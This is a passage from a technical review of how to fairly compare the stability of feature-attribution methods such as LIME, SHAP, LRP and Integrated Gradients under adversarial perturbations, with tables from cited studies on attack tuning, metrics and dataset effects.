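Even with half a million tries, random sampling underestimated the worst case by a factor of 5 to 18. A study that attacks gradient methods with an optimiser but tests LIME on random neighbours would therefore make LIME look more robust than it is. To avoid this, researchers can continue each search until further tries stop finding larger changes. In Huang and colleagues' example, this took about 300 rounds.

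### Attacks aimed at a different target

A perturbation that exploits one method's weaknesses may not exploit another's. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, altered images until their Guided Backpropagation heat maps resembled a chosen target. Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. When Rieger and Hansen explained the same altered images with LRP, the heat maps moved much less towards the target.

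LRP was about as vulnerable as the other methods when Rieger and Hansen attacked each one directly, though it would look robust on the earlier evidence alone. The correlation with the target rose by 0.81 for LRP, 0.77 for Guided Backpropagation, 0.74 for saliency maps and 0.82 for Integrated Gradients. These figures are increases over the correlation before the attack, not final correlations, because some methods produce similar heat maps for any two images.

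Attacks on the prediction have the same problem, since they don't target any explanation. Munilla and Khammas used such an attack to compare SHAP with LIME, and Rajhans and Khawarey also measure how far explanations drift under these attacks. The results are relevant to a security team that expects ordinary attacks on its classifier, but they can make a method look safer than it would be against someone trying to change its explanations.

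Attacking each method separately would make the comparison fairer, but the usual attacks need the derivative of the explanation, which LIME and KernelSHAP don't readily provide. For this reason, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) attacks only Integrated Gradients and two variants, leaving out a further variant because it would take too much computation. It uses random perturbations to compare a wider set of methods. Huang and colleagues' genetic algorithm needs only the inputs, predictions and explanations, so they could apply it to LIME and SHAP as well as to gradient methods.

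### Random error counted as fragility

*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME "an unstable method by design" because it samples randomly. A study that runs LIME, KernelSHAP or SmoothGrad only once per input counts their sampling error as fragility, as OpenXAI's scores showed.

Researchers can measure a method's random variation by rerunning it on the unchanged input. *Inpainting Insights* did this for LIME on images, with the superpixels held fixed. Ralinirina and colleagues suggested that KernelSHAP lost its lead over LIME on their neural network because of sampling error, but their protocol has no repeat runs that could confirm this.

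The cause of LIME's apparent fragility can vary between datasets. Huang and colleagues estimated the probability that a random perturbation would leave the predicted class unchanged but produce an explanation whose correlation with the original was below 0.4. On CelebA, this probability fell from about 31% to 0.4% when LIME used 500 samples instead of 50, which suggests most of the apparent fragility was sampling error. On MNIST, the same increase in samples raised the probability from about 63% to 73%, so sampling error probably wasn't the main cause there.

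### A controlled comparison with binned ages

In November 2026, Patel published a comparison of KernelSHAP and LIME built around this control. Patel examined what happens to an explanation when a data pipeline replaces exact ages with age groups. An earlier paper, *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), had found that such grouping can change SHAP's results. In one example, the attribution to a 22-year-old's age became negligible once the age was grouped into a range.

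Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees to predict whether a person in the Adult census data earns more than $50,000, and kept the forest fixed. The explanations covered 12 features for the same 120 people in every condition. Patel replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin, using three, five or ten bins of either equal width or roughly equal numbers of people. Patel ran KernelSHAP three times on each input and LIME five times, with LIME's default binning switched off.

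The table shows the median change in the attribution to age after binning, divided by the median difference between two runs on the original data. A value above 1 means binning changed the attribution more than re-running the method did. The last column gives the share of people whose predicted class stayed the same but whose change in SHAP attribution to age was larger than 95% of the re-run differences.

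| Age bins | SHAP | LIME | Predicted class changed | Large SHAP change, same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 | 1.7% | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 52% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.15 | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% | 85% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% | 45% |

SHAP's changes after binning exceeded the differences between its re-runs in all six conditions, while LIME's did so in only two. Without the re-runs as a control, a study could have reported six effects for LIME. Values below 1, where the change was smaller than the re-run difference, don't mean that binning had no effect or made LIME steadier, because Patel used the same random draws for the original and binned ages but different draws for the re-runs.

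When explanations were rescaled by their total size, SHAP's changed 3 to 14 times as much as LIME's. The feature rankings hardly changed for either method. The median Spearman correlation between the original and binned explanations was at least 0.979 for both, and the median overlap of the top three features was 100%. Two LIME runs on the original data had a lower correlation, 0.944.

SHAP's larger response isn't necessarily a fault. With three bins of equal width, the forest treats everyone under about 41 as 29, so the model receives a substantially different input. Patel makes this precise for KernelSHAP. If q replaces an age with its bin's midpoint and B is the background data, then

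KernelSHAP(f with binned ages, x, B) = KernelSHAP(f, q(x), q(B))

KernelSHAP builds its artificial inputs by copying each feature from either x or a background row, so binning the ages before or after the copying gives the same result. The measured change is therefore KernelSHAP's response to a new input and new background data, and some of that change may be correct. This equivalence doesn't hold for LIME, which still samples unbinned ages.

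Patel offers three possible reasons for the gap between the methods. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output, so a change in the prediction must change them, while LIME can absorb it in the constant term of its linear model. LIME may also smooth over the jumps between bins by fitting a straight line across them, or its sampling error may hide an effect of similar size. To separate these explanations, Patel suggests narrowing LIME's neighbourhood, which should reveal the effect if smoothing is the cause.

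Patel acknowledges that the study also gave the methods unequal numbers of model predictions. Each KernelSHAP explanation used 60,000 (1,500 feature sets with 40 background rows each), compared with 5,000 for LIME. If LIME's error falls with the square root of its sample size, giving it 60,000 predictions would make the differences between its repeated runs about 3.5 times smaller. LIME's response to binning would then be larger than those differences in four of the six conditions instead of two.

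### Attributions that measure different things

One study may explain a model's probability and another its log-odds. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives an example in which two parts of a text support the same answer. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. A log-odds drop of the same size, from 0.85 to −0.85, would lower the probability from 0.70 to 0.30, a change almost nine times as large.

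Attributions computed from probabilities can look very stable when the model is confident. A study that explained log-odds with TreeSHAP and probabilities with LIME would therefore favour LIME on confident predictions. Rescaling the attributions wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the order of the features can also differ between the two scales, as *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) found with TreeSHAP. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) found that even the sign of a feature's Shapley value can differ.

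Neither scale is always better. In Delaunay's tests, log-odds gave KernelSHAP no consistent advantage on ordinary text. Log-odds were better for revealing that two features could substitute for each other, but worse when both had to be present. Researchers comparing methods should choose the scale that matches their question and use it for every method.

On images, LIME scores superpixels while gradient methods score individual pixels, which can bias a comparison in either direction. If LIME divides a 224 by 224 image into 50 regions, each region covers about 1,000 pixels. When the top two regions swap ranks after a perturbation, the overlap between the old and new top 1,000 pixels can fall from 1 to 0, even if the regions' attributions were nearly equal. But LIME also gives every pixel in a region the same value, so it can't show the fine speckle that makes gradient maps change. Adding up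 each method's attributions over the same fixed regions removes most of this bias, but the comparison then no longer measures detail within a region.

Taking absolute values can hide a change in an attribution. If an attribution moves from (0.5, −0.4) to (0.5, 0.4), the second feature has gone from opposing the prediction to supporting it. The L2 distance between the two is 0.8 with signs kept, but 0 with absolute values. A study that takes absolute values for saliency maps and keeps the signs for SHAP makes the saliency maps look more stable than they are.

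### Different models

Integrated Gradients needs a model with useful gradients and TreeSHAP needs trees, so researchers can't run both on the same model. If TreeSHAP on a forest is more stable than Integrated Gradients on a network, the difference may come from the models rather than the explanation methods. A tree model's explanations can also stay unchanged because the attack failed on the model, which doesn't show that the explanation method is robust.

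LIME and KernelSHAP run on both neural networks and tree models, so they can serve as a reference. If KernelSHAP's explanations change twice as much on the network as on the forest, a similar gap between Integrated Gradients and TreeSHAP is weak evidence that Integrated Gradients is less robust, because the difference may come from the models.

A fragile model can also distort a comparison. *Rethinking Robustness* argues that many tests measure the network's weakness instead of the explanation method's. In one example, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted class of about half the noisy images, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it for 85%. Many differences between explanations would then come from changed predictions.

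The paper proposes comparing explanations only for inputs with the same predicted class and a similar score for that class. To find such inputs, it trains a separate image generator for each original image, which takes a lot of computation. But the experiments allow a large difference in the score, so in practice the main requirement is that the class stays the same.

### Names that cover several things

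"SHAP" alone can refer to methods that behave very differently, so a result for one version shouldn't count for or against the others. Ralinirina and colleagues used TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for the network, and SHAP's lead over LIME disappeared on the network. In the LATEC benchmark, DeepLIFT SHAP ranked near the middle for stability on images, while KernelSHAP tied for last.

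"Robustness" is just as ambiguous. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* distinguishes robustness to changes in the input, the model and the explanation method's settings. Galinkin also includes the number of samples a method needs.

The best-known attack on LIME and SHAP changes the model rather than the input. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) describes biased classifiers built to appear unbiased on the artificial inputs these methods use. Classifiers designed to fool LIME didn't work against SHAP, while those designed to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Neither result shows how explanations of a model that hasn't been manipulated respond to a small input change.

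This difference also made early comparisons hard to interpret. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) discusses both this attack on LIME and SHAP and attacks that manipulate gradient explanations by changing the input. It concludes that the methods' robustness is difficult to assess.

Even tests that change only the input can reward opposite behaviour. Huang and colleagues looked for perturbations that changed the explanation but not the predicted class, and then for the reverse. Among the gradient-based methods they compared on MNIST, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients did best on the first test, while LRP did somewhat better on the second. Averaging makes Integrated Gradients explanations more stable, but it may also keep them the same when the prediction has changed.

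### Settings that choose the winner

Researchers can change the ranking of explanation methods even when they use the same model, inputs and explanations. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) showed this for faithfulness in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. They compared LRP, saliency maps and KernelSHAP by removing the pixels each method ranked highest and tracking how quickly the model's score for the class fell. A faster fall gives a lower result, which counts as more faithful.

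This test requires several choices with no correct answer. Wickstrøm and colleagues allowed three sizes for the group of pixels removed at each step, three ways of replacing the pixels and optional rescaling of the attributions, which gives 18 combinations of common settings. On MNIST, replacing the removed pixels with a blurred version instead of uniform noise moved LRP from last place to first.

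They then searched for settings that favoured each method in turn. These are the results for PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays:

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method (common settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each method could rank first under some settings, though sometimes by a small margin. On ImageNet, saliency maps ranked first in every published comparison, so the settings don't always determine the result.

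As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every reasonable combination and averaging the ranks. Across the four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and saliency maps 0.41, where lower is better. The gap between LRP and KernelSHAP is much smaller than the standard deviations of their ranks, which were 0.14 and 0.31 respectively. The procedure takes a lot of computation, and researchers can still influence the result by choosing which combinations to include.

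The experiments didn't cover stability, but researchers who test stability have to make similar choices, including the size of the perturbation, the number of neighbours and the value of k in a top-k score.

### A fair protocol

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attributions. It asks researchers to report:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
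| 1 | The model, its training and the exact output explained |
| 2 | What counts as a feature, and whether the attributions are signed, rescaled or smoothed |
| 3 | The baseline or background data |
| 4 | How the method represents missing features or generates neighbours |
| 5 | The path, the choice of feature sets or the sampling design |
| 6 | Which mathematical properties the method satisfies |
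| 7 | Sample sizes, random seeds and uncertainty |
| 8 | Whether the explanation changes when the model or its training data are randomised |
| 9 | At least one faithfulness score and one stability score |
| 10 | Known weaknesses that apply in this setting |

Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an accepted standard. It would expose most differences in names, scales and features, but it doesn't require researchers to report how hard they searched for a damaging perturbation or which method they attacked. One of its own worked examples, a credit-risk model explained with TreeSHAP, includes a faithfulness score but no stability score, although item 9 requires both.

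A fair comparison under perturbation therefore needs further steps:

1. Use the same trained model, inputs and output scale for every method. For tree models, compare TreeSHAP with KernelSHAP and LIME, and leave gradient methods out.
2. Name the exact version of each method and fix its baseline, sample size and other settings before looking at the results.
3. Express all the attributions over the same features, keep their signs and rescale them in the same way.
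4. Run each random method several times on the unchanged inputs. Increase its sample size until these differences are small compared with the changes of interest, or report both.
5. Give every method the same random perturbations at several budgets. Analyse perturbations that change the class, or greatly change the output, separately.
6. Attack each method's explanations directly. Use one search that works for all the methods, add gradient-based attacks where possible, and test each perturbation on the other methods too.
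7. Explain the most damaging inputs again with fresh random draws, because a long search can pick out an unlucky run.
8. Report a distance score, a ranking score and a faithfulness score under a range of settings chosen in advance.

Equal search budgets in step 6 can still mislead, because the methods differ enormously in cost. Huang and colleagues measured the time needed to compute and compare 1,000 explanations on one graphics processor:

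| Dataset | Gradient × Input | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02 s | 0.05 s | 26 s | 99 s |
| CelebA | 0.06 s | 0.28 s | 693 s | 740 s |

At these speeds, a genetic search with 500 rounds of 1,000 explanations would take about 10 seconds per MNIST image for Gradient × Input and 14 hours for LIME. On CelebA, LIME would need more than four days per image. In 10 seconds, the search against LIME could try only about 100 inputs. Giving both searches the same number of tries ignores running time that might deter a real attacker, but giving them the same amount of time may make LIME look stable mainly because it is slow.

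Equal numbers of tries don't guarantee equally thorough attacks. Each step of a gradient-based attack uses information about which way to move every pixel, while a black-box search uses only how much the explanation changed. Tries can also differ in computing time, and a single budget can't correct for both differences. Researchers can instead plot the largest change found in the explanation against the number of tries and again against computing time. If one explanation method is more stable on both plots and its curve has levelled off, its advantage is unlikely to be due to the choice of budget. If the order differs between the plots, the number of tries is more relevant to the method's worst case, and computing time is more relevant to what an attacker could do with limited computing resources.

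## How results shift with the dataset, the model and the attack

Even a fair comparison can hold for only one dataset, one model and one attack. Several studies have varied these conditions, and changing any one of them could reverse a ranking of explanation methods.

### Two tree models under three attacks

In July 2026, Rajhans and Khawarey tested random forests and XGBoost on four security datasets. One describes web addresses, half of which lead to phishing pages. The other three describe network traffic: UNSW-NB15, NF-ToN-IoT (internet-connected devices) and HIKARI-2021 (encrypted connections). They standardised the features and allowed each attack to change each feature by up to 0.30 standard deviations.

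Their Robustness Index (RI) is the model's average accuracy over all budgets from zero to that maximum:

RI = (1/ε_max) × ∫ accuracy(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε_max

They approximated the integral with ten evenly spaced budgets. A higher RI means that the predictions, not the explanations, held up better. All three attacks target the prediction and use only the model's outputs:

- ZOO changes one feature at a time by a tiny amount, estimates the gradient from the change in the loss, and steps in the direction that raises the loss.
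- Square Attack makes random changes to blocks of features and keeps those that raise the loss.
- HopSkipJump uses only the predicted class. It finds a point on the decision boundary and then looks for a closer one.

| Dataset | Features | Model | Accuracy without attack | RI, ZOO | RI, Square Attack | RI, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 48 | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
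| | | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 43 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| | | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 10 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| | | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 83 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| | | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

On the phishing data, XGBoost looks almost invulnerable to ZOO, with an RI of 0.980, but its RI falls to 0.362 under Square Attack. ZOO fails because a tree's output is constant between thresholds. Suppose a tree returns 1 when x exceeds 1, the input is x = 1.2, and the attack may change x by up to 0.3. Changing x by 0.001 leaves the output at 1, so ZOO estimates a gradient of zero and has no direction to follow. Square Attack can try x = 0.9 directly, which changes the output.

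Which model looks more robust also depends on the attack. XGBoost had the higher RI on all four datasets under ZOO, but the forest had the higher RI on three of the four under Square Attack. Under HopSkipJump, the forest led on phishing and UNSW-NB15, XGBoost led on HIKARI-2021, and the two were level on NF-ToN-IoT.

ZOO didn't fail for lack of queries. It used 980 per phishing example at each budget, compared with 150 for Square Attack. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps, or letting it examine eight times as many features, didn't lower XGBoost's RI on the phishing data. Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that the attack fails because the model's surface is flat. They didn't vary the size of the tiny change ZOO makes to a feature to estimate the gradient, though, and a larger one would cross more thresholds.

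They also suggest that ZOO estimates gradients better when there are fewer features, because it did far more damage to the forest on NF-ToN-IoT, with 10 features, than on phishing, with 48. Their results on HIKARI-2021 count against this, because the forest's RI was slightly lower there even though that dataset has 83 features.

The position of the thresholds could matter too. Rajhans and Khawarey describe the phishing features as taking two or three values. For a yes-or-no feature coded as 0 and 1, a change of 0.30 standard deviations is at most 0.15. Such a change wouldn't cross a split at 0.5, but if a tree splits at exactly 1, the slightest decrease would send a record with the value 1 down the other branch. Such a difference might explain part of XGBoost's collapse on phishing, but the study didn't examine it.

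Even Square Attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, because a better attack could lower accuracy further. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, compared several attacks with an exact solver, which finds the smallest L∞ change that alters a tree model's prediction. On a large boosted-tree model for MNIST, HopSkipJump needed a change 8.4 times the minimum, while their own attack, which exploits the structure of the trees, needed 2.1 times the minimum. The exact solver took about six minutes per image, and their attack a quarter of a second.

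Retraining can also reverse the order of the models. Rajhans and Khawarey added examples altered by Square Attack to the phishing training data. This raised XGBoost's RI under that attack from 0.372 to 0.755 and lowered the forest's from 0.769 to 0.720. They measured only the predictions after retraining, so the effect on the explanations is unknown.

The same perturbation budget is also more realistic on some datasets than on others. Someone who builds a phishing page controls its address and can change most of the features. In network traffic, the number of packets limits the number of bytes, so an attack that changes each count separately can produce records that no real connection could generate.

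### What the Explainability Stability Index measures

To score the explanations, Rajhans and Khawarey compared TreeSHAP attributions before and after each attack. Let D(ε) be the average absolute change in an attribution at budget ε, over all features and 256 test inputs. Their Explainability Stability Index (ESI) is

ESI = 1 − (1/ε_max) × ∫ [D(ε) / D(ε_max)] dε, from ε = 0 to ε_max

They take a higher ESI to mean more stable explanations. On the phishing data under ZOO, the forest scored 0.287 and XGBoost 0.111. They conclude that XGBoost's explanations are more fragile, and that an attack too weak to change a prediction can still mislead an analyst who relies on the explanation.

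The ESI doesn't support either conclusion on its own, because dividing by D(ε_max) removes the size of the change. The index measures how gradually the attributions change as the budget grows:

| How the attributions change | Change at the largest budget | ESI |
|---|---|---|
| Steadily, in proportion to the budget | 1 | 0.5 |
| Steadily, in proportion to the budget | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| All at once, at the smallest non-zero budget | 0.001 | 0.056 |

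The explanation in the last row barely changes at any budget, yet it gets the worst score. XGBoost's ESI on HIKARI-2021 was also 0.056. This suggests nearly all the change in its attributions had occurred by the time the budget reached 0.033 standard deviations, but we can't tell from the score whether that change was large or small.

Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that the ESI is best for describing a single model across budgets. But they later recommend it as a criterion for choosing between models, and their main finding about explanations is itself a comparison of ESI between models.

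Rajhans and Khawarey report that ZOO's steps against XGBoost are close to random noise, while its steps against the forest partly follow a real gradient, so the two scores measure responses to different kinds of perturbation. To check for this, they recalculated the ESI under Square Attack. They also repeated the main comparison with five random seeds. In the table, the forest's score comes first in each pair.

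| Dataset | ESI under ZOO | ESI under Square Attack | Forest's lead over five runs | Runs in which the forest led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.287 / 0.111 | 0.230 / 0.117 | 0.125 ± 0.087 | 4 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.142 / 0.068 | 0.184 / 0.155 | 0.067 ± 0.015 | 5 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.214 / 0.159 | 0.105 / 0.105 | 0.025 ± 0.082 | 3 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.140 / 0.056 | 0.093 / 0.176 | 0.064 ± 0.068 | 4 |

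The forest's lead was consistent only on UNSW-NB15. On NF-ToN-IoT, the variation between runs was more than three times the average lead, so the comparison is inconclusive, as the researchers say. The finding about attacks on predictions is much firmer than the finding about explanations, because the gap between XGBoost's RI under ZOO and under Square Attack averaged between 0.53 and 0.58 on each dataset and varied by at most 0.035.

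On HIKARI-2021, XGBoost had a higher ESI than the forest under Square Attack. Rajhans and Khawarey dismiss this reversal as an artefact of the normalisation, because XGBoost's attributions changed about ten times as much as the forest's. But they used the same normalisation for every other ESI in the table, so it can't be a reason to discard only this one.

The tenfold difference is also an unfair comparison because TreeSHAP explained log-odds for XGBoost and probabilities for the forest. XGBoost's average change was at most 0.101 in log-odds, and the forest's was at most 0.010 in probability. The same change in log-odds can mean a large or a tiny change in probability, so XGBoost's attributions could have changed more or less than the forest's on a common scale.

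Comparing feature rankings avoids the problem of units. In Tolay's intrusion-detection test, which kept predictions nearly constant, XGBoost's explanations retained fewer of their top five features than the forest's at all three noise levels. This is better evidence that TreeSHAP explanations are less stable for XGBoost than for a forest, and that explanations can change when predictions don't, but it comes from only one dataset.

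### How step size changes the strength of an attack

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an iterative version of FGSM, the one-step attack that moves every feature by the full budget. PGD takes many smaller steps of size α. If a step takes a feature outside the budget, PGD puts it back on the edge of the allowed range:

x ← clip(x + α × sign(∇ₓJ)), where clip keeps each feature within ε of its original value

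FGSM did more damage than PGD in an earlier study of a small neural network, *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026). With a perturbation budget of 0.30 on the phishing data, FGSM reduced accuracy from about 0.91 to 0.30, while PGD reduced it only to about 0.72. This is surprising because PGD can correct its direction after each step, so it should do at least as much damage as FGSM.

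The cause is simple arithmetic. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move a feature by at most 0.10, a third of the budget. Beyond a budget of 0.10, allowing larger changes made no difference to the attack. The two researchers later varied the step size while keeping the number of steps at ten. These are their results on UNSW-NB15, with the largest possible movement added for comparison:

| Attack | Step size | Largest possible movement | RI |
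|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.713 |
| PGD | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.679 |
| PGD | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.674 |

PGD did more damage than FGSM once its steps were large enough to use the whole budget. Ten steps of 0.01 move a feature by at most 0.10, so PGD falls short at budgets larger than that. At a budget of 0.033, four steps in the same direction reach the edge, and clipping leaves the feature there, exactly where FGSM would put it. The July paper gives a different explanation because it mistakenly adds the ten steps up to 0.30, and so concludes that PGD is at full strength at the largest budget and weak at small ones.

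Steps that are too short would weaken the attack on any data, although Rajhans and Khawarey describe the effect as specific to standardised tabular data. They recommend setting the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps. A feature then reaches the limit of the budget only if every step moves it in the same direction, so a somewhat larger step is safer.

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers met the same problem years earlier. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) identifies poor tuning of PGD as a common reason papers overestimated robustness. The stronger attacks that its automated search found typically used a step size of 0.1 instead of 0.025, and at least 60 steps instead of 40. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced a version of PGD that adjusts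 its own step size. It outperformed PGD at every fixed step size tested.

A badly tuned attack can also make explanations look stable. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025), SHAP explanations of financial models became less similar to the originals under FGSM, and even less similar under PGD. A study whose PGD used only a third of its budget might find the reverse and conclude that explanations withstand the more sophisticated attack. Readers can check for this problem by multiplying the number of steps by the step size and comparing the result with the budget. In Ghorbani and colleagues' attack on image explanations, 300 steps of half a brightness level could cover 150 levels, well above the largest budget of 8.

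### Well-trained and badly trained networks

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Robustness*, published in December 2025, that a method's robustness score shouldn't depend on how well someone trained the model. They propose Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR):

OSR(x) = average of ‖φ(x̃) − φ(x)‖₂ over inputs x̃ similar to x

A lower OSR means a more stable explanation. An input counts as similar to x if it lies within a set L2 distance of x and its logit for the predicted class differs from that of x by at most δ. The older score, called sensitivity, uses the same distance between attributions but compares x with nearby training images that have the same predicted class.

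For each of three image datasets, Kiourti and colleagues trained one network properly and stopped training another after one or two passes through the data. They then ranked gradient-based methods and a few others, but not LIME or SHAP, on both networks.

| Dataset | Accuracy, well trained | Accuracy, badly trained | Example of a changed rank under sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 69% | SmoothGrad rose from second to first |
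| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 56.9% | Integrated Gradients rose from last to fourth |
| Chest X-rays | 94.5% | 76.5% | Guided Backpropagation fell from third to last |

On each dataset, OSR ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both networks. Kiourti and colleagues take this as evidence that OSR measures the explanation method and not the network. The consistency is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the order is right, because a biased score could also give the same order on both networks. OSR doesn't rescale the attributions, so, like max-sensitivity, it favours methods with small attributions, whichever network is used.

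The inputs that count as similar may not be very similar either. Kiourti and colleagues set δ to 5. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 5 in the predicted class's logit divides the odds of that class by about 148. The penalty they use to train their image generators is positive when the logit has dropped by less than δ and zero when it has dropped by more. As printed, this penalty rewards a generator for moving away from the original prediction, although the definition requires the generator to stay close to it.

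SmoothGrad was the second most stable method under OSR but had the lowest fidelity, which measured faithfulness. Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input were less stable but more faithful. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether stability and faithfulness conflict in trained networks.

Part of this pattern could come from the fidelity test, which replaces random sets of pixels with a baseline and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the pixels' attributions. For a linear model with a black baseline, the drop is exactly the sum of the Gradient × Input attributions, so the test gives an advantage to methods that multiply by the input. Neither SmoothGrad nor plain saliency maps do this, so this advantage can't explain why SmoothGrad scored below saliency maps. Yeh and colleagues found the opposite on MNIST using an infidelity measure, so the apparent conflict may depend on the faithfulness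 test as well as on the amount of smoothing.

### Rankings on other datasets and architectures

In each of Kiourti and colleagues' pairs, the networks had the same architecture and differed only in how long they had trained. A larger benchmark suggests that this is an easy test of consistency. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) ranked eight gradient-based and related methods on six convolutional networks and four image datasets (satellite images, food, everyday objects and scenes). Their benchmark, Meta-Rank, tests faithfulness, not stability. It removes either the most relevant or the least relevant pixels first and tracks how fast the network's performance falls.

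Rankings hardly changed between four stages of one network's training, from epoch 50 to epoch 200. They often changed when the researchers switched to another architecture, dataset or order of removal. Duan and colleagues call a Spearman correlation above 0.8 between two rankings strong:

| What differed between the two rankings | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
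| Order in which pixels were removed | 0 of 9 |

LRP, for example, was the worst method on ImageNet for Inception-v4 but did much better on the same dataset for ResNet-18 and VGG-19.

A threshold of 0.8 is strict for a list of eight methods. If one method drops from first to fifth and the four below it each move up a place, the correlation falls to 0.76. Many of the pairs without a strong correlation could therefore still agree on the order of most of the methods.

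To produce an overall order, Duan and colleagues convert the share of cases in which one method beats another into a difference between their scores:

scoreₚ − score_q = log [P / (1 − P)], where P is the share of cases in which method p beats method q

Gradient × Input had the highest overall score, 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07. The difference of 0.25 implies that Gradient × Input beats Integrated Gradients in about 56% of cases, which is little better than chance. Deconvolution, an older method related to the gradient methods, came last with −3.97, so the benchmark is more reliable for identifying a poor method than for picking the best one.

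Klein and colleagues drew a more optimistic conclusion from LATEC, where rankings usually carried over between datasets and architectures as long as the type of data stayed the same. The exceptions were LRP and the Grad-CAM family, whose ranks differed more between architectures. Rankings changed a lot between images, volumes and point clouds, though robustness rankings changed less than faithfulness rankings.

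The results of LATEC and Meta-Rank may be compatible. LATEC includes methods that perform very differently, such as LIME and Expected Gradients on images, and large gaps tend to survive a change of dataset. Meta-Rank leaves out LIME and SHAP and compares methods that are more alike, so small differences can change their order. OpenXAI's results on tabular data fit this explanation, since the order changed between datasets only within its less stable group of methods. Practitioners can therefore trust a large published gap in stability between groups of methods more than the exact order within a group.

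### Whether stability can be separated from the model

Kiourti and colleagues want a stability score that describes the explanation method alone. Such a score would help a software developer choose one method for many future models, and help a researcher tell whether an erratic explanation comes from the method or from a poor model.

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that a statement about stability makes sense only if it specifies both the model and the explanation method. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each X-ray's heat maps before and after fine-tuning, the last stage of training, so the experiment changed the model and not the input. They used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

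The heat maps came from Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, which weights each position in a feature map by its own gradient. The overlap score is the intersection over union of the highlighted areas, and the correlation compares the full heat maps.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
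| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 ranks first with LayerCAM and DenseNet201 ranks first with Grad-CAM++. Only these top two networks change places, and ResNet50V2 is last with both methods, although Elangovan and Ting call the change a complete reversal. When stability is measured by correlation, ResNet50V2 ranks first with both methods, although they describe its explanations as a universal failure. In this comparison, the choice of score affects the ranking at least as much as the choice of method.

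Overlap scores may also be high because the highlighted areas are large. Two unrelated heat maps that each covered seven eighths of the image would overlap by about 0.78 on average, which is InceptionV3's score with LayerCAM. The low correlation for that pair, 0.22, is consistent with this explanation. The experiment supports the claim that stability depends on the pairing of model and explanation method, but it is weak evidence about which architectures have stable explanations.

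Which method is more stable can depend on the function being explained, even when neither method makes a mistake. The gradient of a linear function such as 2x₁ + 3x₂ is (2, 3) everywhere, while its SHAP values change with the input because each depends on a feature's value as well as its weight. For max(x₁, x₂) near a tie, a small change in the input can switch the gradient from (1, 0) to (0, 1) while the SHAP values hardly change.

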